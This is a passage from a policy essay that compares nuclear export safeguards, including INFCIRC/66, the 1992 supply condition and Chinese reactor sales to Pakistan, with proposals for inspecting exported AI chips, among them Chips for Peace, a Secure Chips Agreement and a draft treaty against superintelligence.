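The proposed ban on producing weapons material, which would have covered the activity that the exemption left alone, offers more direct evidence of harm. Ahmed explains that Pakistan has used the growth of India's uninspected programme to justify holding up the negotiations. The Conference on Disarmament, which would negotiate the treaty, works by consensus, so Pakistan can block the negotiations alone. The exemption gave Pakistan a better argument for refusing, but it may not have been decisive, because Pakistan had argued since the 1990s that any ban should also deal with India's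 larger existing stocks.

### Chinese reactors in Pakistan

China's trade with Pakistan tested whether suppliers could keep to the 1992 condition. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had built one power reactor at Chashma and agreed to build a second. It later agreed to supply two more at Chashma and two at Karachi.

China said its older agreements with Pakistan covered the new reactors. The United States disagreed and said in 2010 that selling the two at Chashma would require an exemption like India's. China went ahead without one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, and the Group decides by consensus, so the other members could object but not stop the sale.

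Pakistan obtained much the same combination of imported reactors and uninspected weapons plants as India, without making the commitments India made. The 2008 exemption for India had weakened the American objection to China's supplying Pakistan, though China had been doing so since long before then and might have continued anyway.

A strict rule for chips would face the same problem if one large supplier wanted to help a friendly state. Once Huawei had chips to spare, a state that refused comprehensive inspection could buy from it, and American suppliers would lose both the sale and the right to inspect.

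### AI before a comprehensive treaty

AI in 2026 is closer to nuclear energy in 1961 than in 1992, because there is no comprehensive treaty to join. A government that accepts inspection only of imported chips is therefore not escaping obligations that others have accepted, and the objection that partial inspection rewards countries outside a treaty has little force for now. It could still matter later, because governments that expect easy terms to continue will have less reason to join a treaty when one appears.

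However, the main supplier is less open to international control than it was in 1961. The United States had helped to found the IAEA and then wanted it to take over inspection. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The American government still opposed strong AI regulation in late 2026, although it was adding conditions to its own chip exports.

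Export checks can train officials and test equipment, but they will not lead to a comprehensive agreement if the country that runs them does not want one. Other governments may also suspect that the checks exist to protect America's lead in AI.

During the nuclear negotiations, states without nuclear weapons feared that inspection would put their industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-weapon states responded by volunteering to accept IAEA safeguards on their own commercial plants. According to Baker, this step was reportedly critical to easing the fear. The United States might reduce chip buyers' suspicion in a similar way, by opening some American commercial data centres to the same inspectors who would visit the buyers' data centres. Without such an offer, a buyer could reasonably ask why only importers should be inspected.

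### Proposals that tie chips to obligations

Several AI proposals would use access to chips to persuade states to accept wider rules. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests an alliance led by the United States and other democracies. Its members would regulate their most advanced AI systems and share the benefits of safe ones. They would also keep high-risk systems out of the hands of non-members, and could use export controls on chips and cloud computing to do so.

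Under O'Keefe's plan, non-members could still have access on conditions that the members set together. This would allow something like an item-specific agreement, except that a group would negotiate the terms instead of one supplier. O'Keefe warns that a state might collect chips and models as its share of the benefits and then leave. The plan would also be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside, which has become more likely since 2024.

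*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would take effect in stages. Suppliers would first give each chip a unique identity and record transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. They would then add random audits and hardware security features. They would not withhold chips from states outside the international agency until the final stage. Most of the early work would therefore be useful even if the agency was never created.

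According to the proposal, such a rule would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production, and some states would resent it as they resent the NPT. But it would offer China a way to regain access to chips by accepting verified rules. The proposal also relies on chips becoming obsolete so quickly that a state could not stockpile enough to stay competitive for long.

#### A treaty that shuts out non-parties

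*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is much stricter. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction if built with anything like present methods. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a fortieth of the 2024 run in the earlier examples. It would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. At the speed used in those examples, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit.

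American export rules have a much higher threshold than the draft treaty. The November 2026 rule on remote access generally requires a licence for more than about 760 H200s, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days. Inspectors who enforced only the American rule would miss many clusters that the draft treaty is meant to cover.

Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-party states. If a non-party state seemed to be developing superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. According to notes published by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, non-parties could still rent chips in member countries because inspectors would be monitoring those chips. Members could ban such rentals later. Monitoring rented chips is close to item-specific inspection, except that the chips never leave the members' territory.

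The notes advise against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the danger is already clear and there may be little time. They compare one superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Someone who accepts that comparison will not be much reassured by a system that leaves half a country's chips uninspected. Partial inspection is easier to defend if the feared programmes are less catastrophic, or if governments have years to extend it. Much of the disagreement with Baker is therefore about how severe and how near the danger is.

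A related draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a gradual route to an agreement, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited disclosures. Later they would exchange confidential information about data centres, notify each other of large training runs and test ways to verify chip use before accepting binding limits. This partial inspection would differ from conditions on exported chips because it would cover both countries' domestic computing instead of one country's imports.

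The same draft addresses O'Keefe's worry about states that take the benefits and leave. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its monitored clusters or make them permanently unusable. A government determined to leave would probably not cooperate, since North Korea left the NPT and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

#### No AI proposal based on INFCIRC/66

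No AI proposal seems to name INFCIRC/66 as its model. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers 24 IAEA tools but excludes the different types of safeguards agreement. The comparison between item-specific safeguards and chip exports therefore relies on the nuclear documents and the export rules themselves.

### Three ways to organise inspection

**Supplier-run checks** are the quickest to start, because a supplier can begin under its own export law. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes visits by export officials and chips that report their location and stop working if moved to a forbidden country. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls depend on verifying who uses chips and for what, and that the controls do not themselves provide a way to do this.

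International inspection of supplied items would follow INFCIRC/66 most closely, but no inspectorate exists to carry it out. Krawec rates the feasibility of detailed hardware inventories for data centres as low because no central body can demand them. A supplier could partly solve this problem by making the inventory a condition of sale and having the buyer send it to an international body.

If suppliers export only to states that accept a comprehensive agreement, states have the most reason to join, but inspectors have nothing to inspect in a state that refuses. This policy requires that a comprehensive agreement exist and that suppliers not undercut one another.

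| | Supplier-run checks | International inspection of supplied items | Supply only under comprehensive rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear example | American inspection in the 1950s | INFCIRC/66 agreements | The 1992 supply condition |
| AI example | American export licences | None yet, though *Chips for Peace* leaves room for it | The Secure Chips Agreement |
| Needed first | Export law and the host government's cooperation | An inspectorate and an agreement with each state | A comprehensive agreement and united suppliers |
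| Help towards a wider agreement | Tests methods, but one government controls the results | Trains independent inspectors and sets precedents | Gives states a strong reason to join |
| Main risk to a wider agreement | Other states see the checks as a tool of American policy | States settle for partial inspection | States that refuse buy elsewhere or make their own chips |

Suppliers could move from item-specific inspection to requiring a comprehensive agreement as one develops, if they avoid committing to today's terms for too long. The 1992 condition did not apply to existing contracts, and Russia relied on a 1988 agreement to build two large reactors in India. A chip supplier could instead accept inspection of just the supplied chips for a delivery that will be obsolete in four or five years, and state that later deliveries will depend on the buyer joining any comprehensive agreement then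 in force. The buyer would get chips now, but would know that it might not get the next generation if it stayed outside the agreement.
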